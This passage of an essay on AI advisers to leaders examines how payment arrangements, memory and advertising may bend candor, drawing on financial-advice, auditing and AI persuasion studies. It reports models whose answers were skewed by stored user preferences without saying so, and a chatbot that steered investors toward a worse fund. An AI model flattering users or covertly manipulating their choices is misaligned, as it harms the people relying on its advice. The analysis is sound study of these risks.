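These are the shares of correct answers on one of the two sets of questions that Zhao and colleagues used. Most models handled open disagreement fairly well and background information badly. The eight models acknowledged its influence in only 23 to 49 percent of their answers to these questions. Accuracy partly recovered when a second model first removed the biasing information, rising from 24 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, for example. Biasing information did not always reduce accuracy, since Claude Opus 4.5 lost none when given preferences directly on the other, more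 demanding set.

The researchers wrote the preferences to do as much damage as possible, so these figures overstate the effect in an ordinary office. But an AI assistant that has worked with a minister for a year will have stored a lot of such information, including the minister's speeches, past decisions and favorite arguments. If the minister argues with the assistant and its answer doesn't change, the minister may conclude that the assistant is candid, even when stored information that never came up in the conversation has shaped the answer. Testing the assistant without its memory would miss this, so the minister's office should also test it with its memory switched on.

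AI safety research offers some evidence about questions without clear answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals. No one knew which project would succeed, so they used the judgments of ten experienced researchers as the standard. These experts initially agreed with each other 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent among judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about after discussing the proposals in pairs.

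The team kept 92 pairs in which one researcher had confidently scored one proposal much higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most of the others did about as well as guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

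This tests judgment rather than candor, because the models had no client to please. It also measures agreement with experts whose schedule allowed about six minutes to assess each proposal and four to discuss it. But one of the models' faults would matter to a leader. When two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much credit to the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues found that removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points, although on only 18 pairs. Forethought similarly complained that models accepted executives' questions as posed.

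Models are thus most dependable on questions that have checkable answers and on which developers have trained them to be firm. A checkable answer alone does not guarantee candor. Leaders may prefer to ask the safer questions anyway, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred to use a chatbot for tasks with a correct answer. The pair discussions in TASTE suggest that, on other questions, a leader could improve the advice with little effort by having two advisers judge a plan separately, argue about it, and then say how confident they are.

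### Blame for ignoring good advice

A public record of success could also make it harder for leaders to excuse ignoring an adviser. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, an interview about a world with AI more capable than today's, Shulman argues that leaders get away with bad decisions partly because people can't agree on what a responsible person would have done. If everyone could see that an AI adviser's judgment was better than any human's, a politician who ignored its advice, or never asked for it, could not use that disagreement as an excuse. The episode summary compares such a politician to a company executive who fakes the accounts.

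Shulman applies the idea to Covid-19. Operation Warp Speed, the US program that paid for vaccines before trials had finished, was large by historical standards, but in his view it should have been at least ten times larger. Officials feared the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that didn't work, and nobody would blame them as directly for deaths caused by delay. Publicly available AI advice would reverse these incentives, because politicians could cite the advice if they followed it and the vaccine failed, but would look worse to voters if they rejected it and things went wrong.

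This has the same weakness as pension boards' use of consultants to protect themselves from blame. If leaders are blamed whenever they depart from an AI model's advice, they will follow it even when it is wrong, including when they have information the model lacks. The arrangement is worth having only if the public is right about how good the adviser is.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber favors trusted AI advisers but doubts that people will be able to confirm that the advisers' policy advice is wise. He adds that many groups will have reasons to advertise their AI as truthful, a practice he calls "truth-washing." A government could point to its own supposedly neutral model whenever an independent one disagreed.

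Advice is harder to validate than a forecast because it combines predictions with judgments about what matters. A model might correctly forecast how many lives closing schools would save and how much learning children would lose. A leader could use the model's forecasting record to judge how far to trust those two numbers, but no such record could establish how to weigh lives against learning. A leader who rejected the model's recommendation could reasonably say that voters had chosen a government with different priorities.

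Shulman's argument therefore works best for the parts of a decision that a model can forecast. Before a major vote, a parliament could require ministers to publish a tested model's predictions of costs, deaths or delays, along with its record on similar questions. A minister could still accept those outcomes for the sake of another goal, but would find it harder to claim afterward that nobody had predicted them.

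## Who pays for the advice, and who bears the cost of mistakes?

A parliament that wants independent predictions about a policy has to fund them. Otherwise it has to rely on predictions that ministers fund. Whoever funds an adviser can affect the advice without giving instructions, because advisers learn which answers bring in money. In retail finance, a fund company often pays the adviser. Several kinds of payer fund AI models, and many of these payers lose little when the advice is bad.

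| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gets the advice | Who bears most of the losses | What earns the seller more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Fund company, which recovers the money through the client's fees | Client | Client | A sale |
| Flat fee | Client | Client | Client | A client who stays |
| Personal AI subscription | User | User | User | Renewal |
| Employer contract | Employer | Staff and executives | Shareholders and employees | Renewal by the employer |
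| Government contract | Taxpayers | Officials and ministers | Citizens | Renewal by the government |
| Advertising | Advertisers | User | User | More use and more clicks |
| AI service sold below cost | The developer's investors | User | User, and investors if profits never come | Growth |

When someone pays a flat fee or a personal subscription for advice on ordinary personal decisions, they are also the client and the person who loses most from a mistake. A government contract separates these three roles. Taxpayers pay, but a minister's office may have a large say in whether to renew the contract, so the developer has more reason to please the minister than the public.

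### How a commission biases advice

Imagine a client with $100,000 to invest for a year. Fund A should earn the client $5,000 after charges. Fund B should earn $4,000, and pays the adviser a commission of $600. The adviser cares about the client, but values each dollar of the client's gain at only 50 cents. To the adviser, recommending A is worth

0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500,

while recommending B is worth

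0.5 × $4,000 + $600 = $2,600.

The adviser recommends B, so the client loses $1,000 and the adviser gains $600. If the client instead paid the adviser a flat $600 regardless of the fund, the adviser would recommend A, and the client would keep $4,400 after the fee.

This adviser would still steer the client away from B if it cost the client more than $1,200 a year, because half of that loss would outweigh the commission. Much of the harm from commissions therefore comes from losses that are modest in any one year but add up over decades. Feng, Li and Liu (2025) report in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* that portfolios chosen with an adviser cost about 2.5 percent a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust automatically as the saver ages. On $100,000, the difference is about $1,500 a year. Commissions may not explain all of this difference, since many Canadian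 advisers bought expensive funds for themselves.

Automation does not remove the problem. Robo-advisers, programs that choose and manage a portfolio, often charge a percentage of the client's savings instead of a commission. Feng and colleagues point out that these programs often favor funds run by their owners, who then also collect those funds' fees.

An AI developer that sells subscriptions earns no commission, but it can lose customers. Suppose an unwelcome objection makes a subscriber 1 percentage point more likely to leave. If that subscriber would otherwise have paid $20 a month for two more years, the objection costs the developer an average of $4.80, or 1 percent of $480. If the same objection makes a government 1 point less likely to renew a $200 million contract, the average cost is $2 million. The developer therefore has a much stronger financial reason to avoid annoying a minister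 than to avoid annoying any one subscriber.

### The auditors in Gujarat

Some of the strongest evidence that payment affects what people report comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to send the state's environmental regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

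Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. The team's project report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), estimates that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Plants and auditors said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

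The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They had independent technical staff repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were more accurate.

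Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80 percent. Auditors under the old system cheated by reporting readings just below the limit. They put 73 percent of airborne particle readings there, while independent checks found only 19 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

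Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Those plants stood to lose the most from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The researchers made the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might have achieved little if plants could still have chosen them, or if nobody had checked the readings. The checks would also be harder to copy for a political adviser, because nobody can repeat a war to test the advice in the way that an engineer can measure a chimney again a week later.

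### Ratings that borrowers pay for

Factory owners wanted false reports. Credit ratings are a useful case for asking whether it matters as much who pays when skilled readers want true ones. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower commonly pays for the grade, while the readers include banks, pension funds and other professional investors who could lose money.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that still suggest bias. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debt resold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and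 the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Neither study was an experiment, and the two agencies may have used different methods. But the pattern is what we would expect if payers influenced ratings, and it appeared in a market full of experts. One reason borrowers still pay for ratings is that they are willing to, while each investor would rather let someone else pay because an investor who buys a rating cannot easily stop others from learning it.

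In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required upfront payment for ratings. This makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee after seeing a disappointing rating, but the borrower can still take its next bond to another agency. An AI subscription has the same weakness, because the user pays before seeing the answers but can cancel if the answers are unwelcome.

### How AI developers earn money

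OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue for the company: consumer subscriptions, business products, usage charges for software that draws on its models, and advertising. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. Just over 100 million pay for it, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, so roughly nine in ten users do not.

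OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Advertising was a small but fast-growing part of this. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts it at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period and $1 billion at the end of August. That is about 6 percent of the total, although a figure taken just after a shopping peak may overstate a normal month. More than 100,000 companies were advertising on ChatGPT by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

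Anthropic is strongest among business customers. Huxiu puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. When a business pays, managers who care about finished work often decide whether to renew, and they may value a model that catches errors. But if the customer is the chief executive's office, the person deciding may be the one whose errors the model catches.

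Developers have offered their models to US agencies at nominal prices, presumably hoping for larger contracts later. A developer in that position has little current revenue to lose by being candid, but it risks losing those later contracts. Governments can also go further than canceling a contract, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

Investors pay for part of what users receive. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter. Revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, so if that is the same quarter, the company spent around $2.35 for every dollar it earned. Some of this spending goes to developing future models, so the loss does not prove that OpenAI sells each answer below cost. But it does mean the company depends on investors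 who expect growth, and revenue at the end of November was about 20 percent below its internal target. A developer under that pressure is less able to accept losing users, which an unusually candid default might cause.

### Advertising beside the answers

OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels ads as sponsored and shows them apart from the answer. Advertisers cannot read conversations, and they receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*: "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you."

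The separation between ads and answers is partly technical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that chooses ads and a separate one that writes replies. A language model interprets the conversation and suggests possible ads, but the ads are not supposed to affect the replies.

Under OpenAI's rules, a company cannot pay ChatGPT to recommend its product the way a fund company pays a broker, but advertising could still affect candor indirectly. The developer gets more chances to show advertisements when users talk longer, and people may talk longer to a chatbot that agrees with them. Subscribers who pay a fixed price do not create this incentive, since their extra conversations add computing costs but no revenue. The rules do not address the incentive because they cover advertisers' influence on answers rather than the company's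 own interest in how much people use the product.

Few powerful people are likely to see these advertisements while working. OpenAI shows them only on the free version and on Go, its cheapest subscription, not on its business plans. When it began testing them, it also barred them from appearing near political topics. A mayor using the free version to plan a road could still see some. The larger risk is that a developer trains a model partly on what keeps free users engaged and then sells the same model to governments.

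### When the payer does influence the answer

Experiments show how much could go wrong without the separation. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored. People who used search with promoted placement chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time, barely more than if they had picked at random. People who used a chatbot that tried to persuade them chose one 61.2 percent of the time. Most did not notice the steering, and a visible "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce it.

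The sponsored-book experiment measures influence rather than harm, because a sponsored book may be as good as any other. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) studied a choice with a wrong answer. Participants in the investor role decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3 percent.

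If x is the amount invested each period, the final value is proportional to

(x − 2) × 0.91 for the first fund, and (x − 6) × 0.97 for the second.

The first fund is better when x is below about 66.7 and the second is better when x is above that, whatever the market does. The wrong choice was easy to make, and it would leave someone who invested all 100 units each period only about 2 percent poorer.

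Without advice, 64 percent of investors chose the better fund. Other investors consulted a chatbot or a person before choosing, and the researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Some of these advisers were ordinary participants, and others said they worked as financial advisers.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
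|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no sponsor mentioned | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, described as the investor's bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |
| Ordinary participant | 80% | 49% |

In these figures from Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot helped people about as effectively as it misled them. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, chose the better fund 99 percent of the time when the researchers simply asked it to, so its bad advice came from its instructions rather than an inability to identify the better fund.

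The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary participants. The comparison with professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors consulted a professional, and the gap when both promoted the worse fund could easily be due to chance. A bank that replaced its sales staff with a chatbot could hold far more conversations, though each might not be much more persuasive.

Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with Schoar and Sun's finding that people trusted a flat-fee adviser more than one who disclosed a commission, but the disclosures were different. The Boston adviser described a commission on the funds being sold, while the investors in this experiment learned only that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. They had reason to be suspicious, but could not tell which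 way to correct because they did not know which fund earned the bonus. A more specific warning might work better, although the label in the bookshop experiment named the sponsored product and still had little effect.

Bad advice also misled people who would have chosen well on their own. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 88 percent picked the better fund without advice. That share was 48 percent when the chatbot promoted the worse fund and 71 percent when an ordinary participant did. Some may have followed a simple rule, such as avoiding the higher percentage fee, that happened to give the right answer. They were not necessarily experts, so the result is a warning to confident leaders but doesn't prove that knowledge offers no protection.

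Investors were slightly less satisfied with the chatbot when it promoted the worse fund, rating it 3.75 out of 5 versus 4.08 for the better one. They could not see the harm but may have sensed a problem. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit. They also propose that firms should not recommend a product when another available product is always better, unless they record a reason specific to the client. That rule suits funds with identical holdings but would rarely apply to government policies, because few are worse than the alternative in every possible circumstance.

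### When other people bear the losses

A retail client who ignores good advice loses their own money. When a leader ignores good advice, most of the loss falls on citizens, employees or shareholders, who usually neither chose the adviser nor had a say in how the leader used it.

Suppose a large project has a 30 percent chance of failing, which would cost $1 billion, and a candid adviser has found a change that would reduce the chance to 10 percent. Following the advice is worth 20 percent of $1 billion, or $200 million. But the person in charge would also have to admit a mistake in public, which they dislike as much as losing $500,000.

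| Person in charge | Share of the loss they bear | Personal gain from heeding the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the whole company | All of it | $200 million |
| Chief executive with 0.1% of the shares | One-thousandth | $200,000 |
| Head of government, in a country of 50 million taxpayers | One fifty-millionth | $4 |

If all three cared only about their own money and embarrassment, the owner would follow the advice and the other two would not, even though the advice is equally good in each case.

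Most leaders care about more than that. Many want to do their jobs well, and a disaster can end a career or ruin a reputation. But the harm to a leader's career depends on whether they are blamed, and blame is an unreliable substitute for bearing the loss. A leader may suffer nothing from a failure that comes after they retire, while publicly changing their mind hurts them now. Krafton's chief executive feared looking like a "pushover" over an earnout that the company, not he, would have to pay.

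People who bear the loss from a bad decision have a reason to listen to advice, but they don't always listen. The German brokerage clients had their own savings at stake and mostly ignored the advice. That reason is weaker for leaders. Someone who loses little from a bad decision has less reason to tolerate an adviser who spoils a good mood or delays an announcement.

Who pays for advice affects whether leaders seek candor differently from whether they heed it. Leaders pay little for advice themselves because taxpayers or shareholders cover the bill, so they may commission far more of it than a private investor would. But heeding the advice still requires them to give something up. A government could therefore spend heavily on candid advisers and change few decisions because of them.

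Citizens could pay for better advice themselves, but each has little reason to hire an adviser for everyone else's benefit. In the example, each of 50 million taxpayers would gain $4 if the head of government listened. Professional investors face a similar problem with credit ratings. A legislature can solve the problem by paying for advice on behalf of all taxpayers, and a board can do the same for shareholders.

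### Boards, legislatures and insurers

An outside body can help by paying for the advice, receiving it, or both. In Gujarat, the regulator had received every audit report since 1996, but this achieved little while plants chose and paid the auditors. The reports became useful after the researchers took both powers away from the plants. A board is in the regulator's old position if it only receives copies of advice from an AI model that the chief executive chose and configured.

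A company's board could choose and pay for a model that reviews every takeover above a certain size. So and Imas's results, though uncertain, suggest that a model reporting to the board would give less weight to the chief executive's bonus. But directors who owe their seats to the chief executive may not want a candid reviewer either.

Legislatures already pay for some advice that governments dislike. The US Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress rather than the president, estimates what proposed laws would cost. A similar office could run its own AI model and publish its forecasts. This works less well in countries where the head of government's party controls the legislature and can cut the office's budget, so an office there would need funding fixed for several years at a time.

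Many companies buy insurance against lawsuits over their executives' decisions, so the insurer loses money when a reckless decision leads to a claim. It could charge less if the company agreed to have a candid model review major plans. But the insurer would care only about losses it covers, and since it gains nothing when a bold plan succeeds, it would prefer advice that is too cautious. No ordinary policy covers the cost of a foolish war or a badly designed pension reform, so insurers have little to offer heads of government.

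### Whether leaders would still confide

The main objection to these arrangements is that leaders will share less with an adviser who reports to someone else, just as the chief executives in Ferreira and Li's theory avoid asking the board.

The loss from having an adviser report to the board could outweigh the gain. Suppose a leader takes ten plans a year to a private adviser and changes two because of the advice. If the adviser starts reporting to the board, the leader may bring only four. The leader would then have to change at least three of the four for the arrangement to improve on private advice, and the six plans kept back are likely to include the worst ones.

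Other professions handle this by separating the two jobs. A lawyer keeps a client's secrets so the client will speak freely, while an auditor reports to people outside management. A leader could likewise have a private AI model for half-formed ideas, and the board or legislature could have another that reviews the final plan. The second model would add little cost.

The reviewing model could work from documents, so it would not need the leader to confide in it. Gujarat's auditors took samples from chimneys and drains instead of asking managers how much they polluted. Similarly, before approving a takeover, a board can demand the contract, financial projections and legal opinions and give them to a model it chooses. The leader could still withhold inconvenient documents from the board, but that is riskier than not asking a question.

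This works best for decisions that need someone else's approval, such as budgets, laws and large purchases. A president who orders a military strike overnight may consult only a private adviser. A small legislative committee could review the advice in secret afterward, which would be too late to stop the strike but might make the president more careful about the next one.
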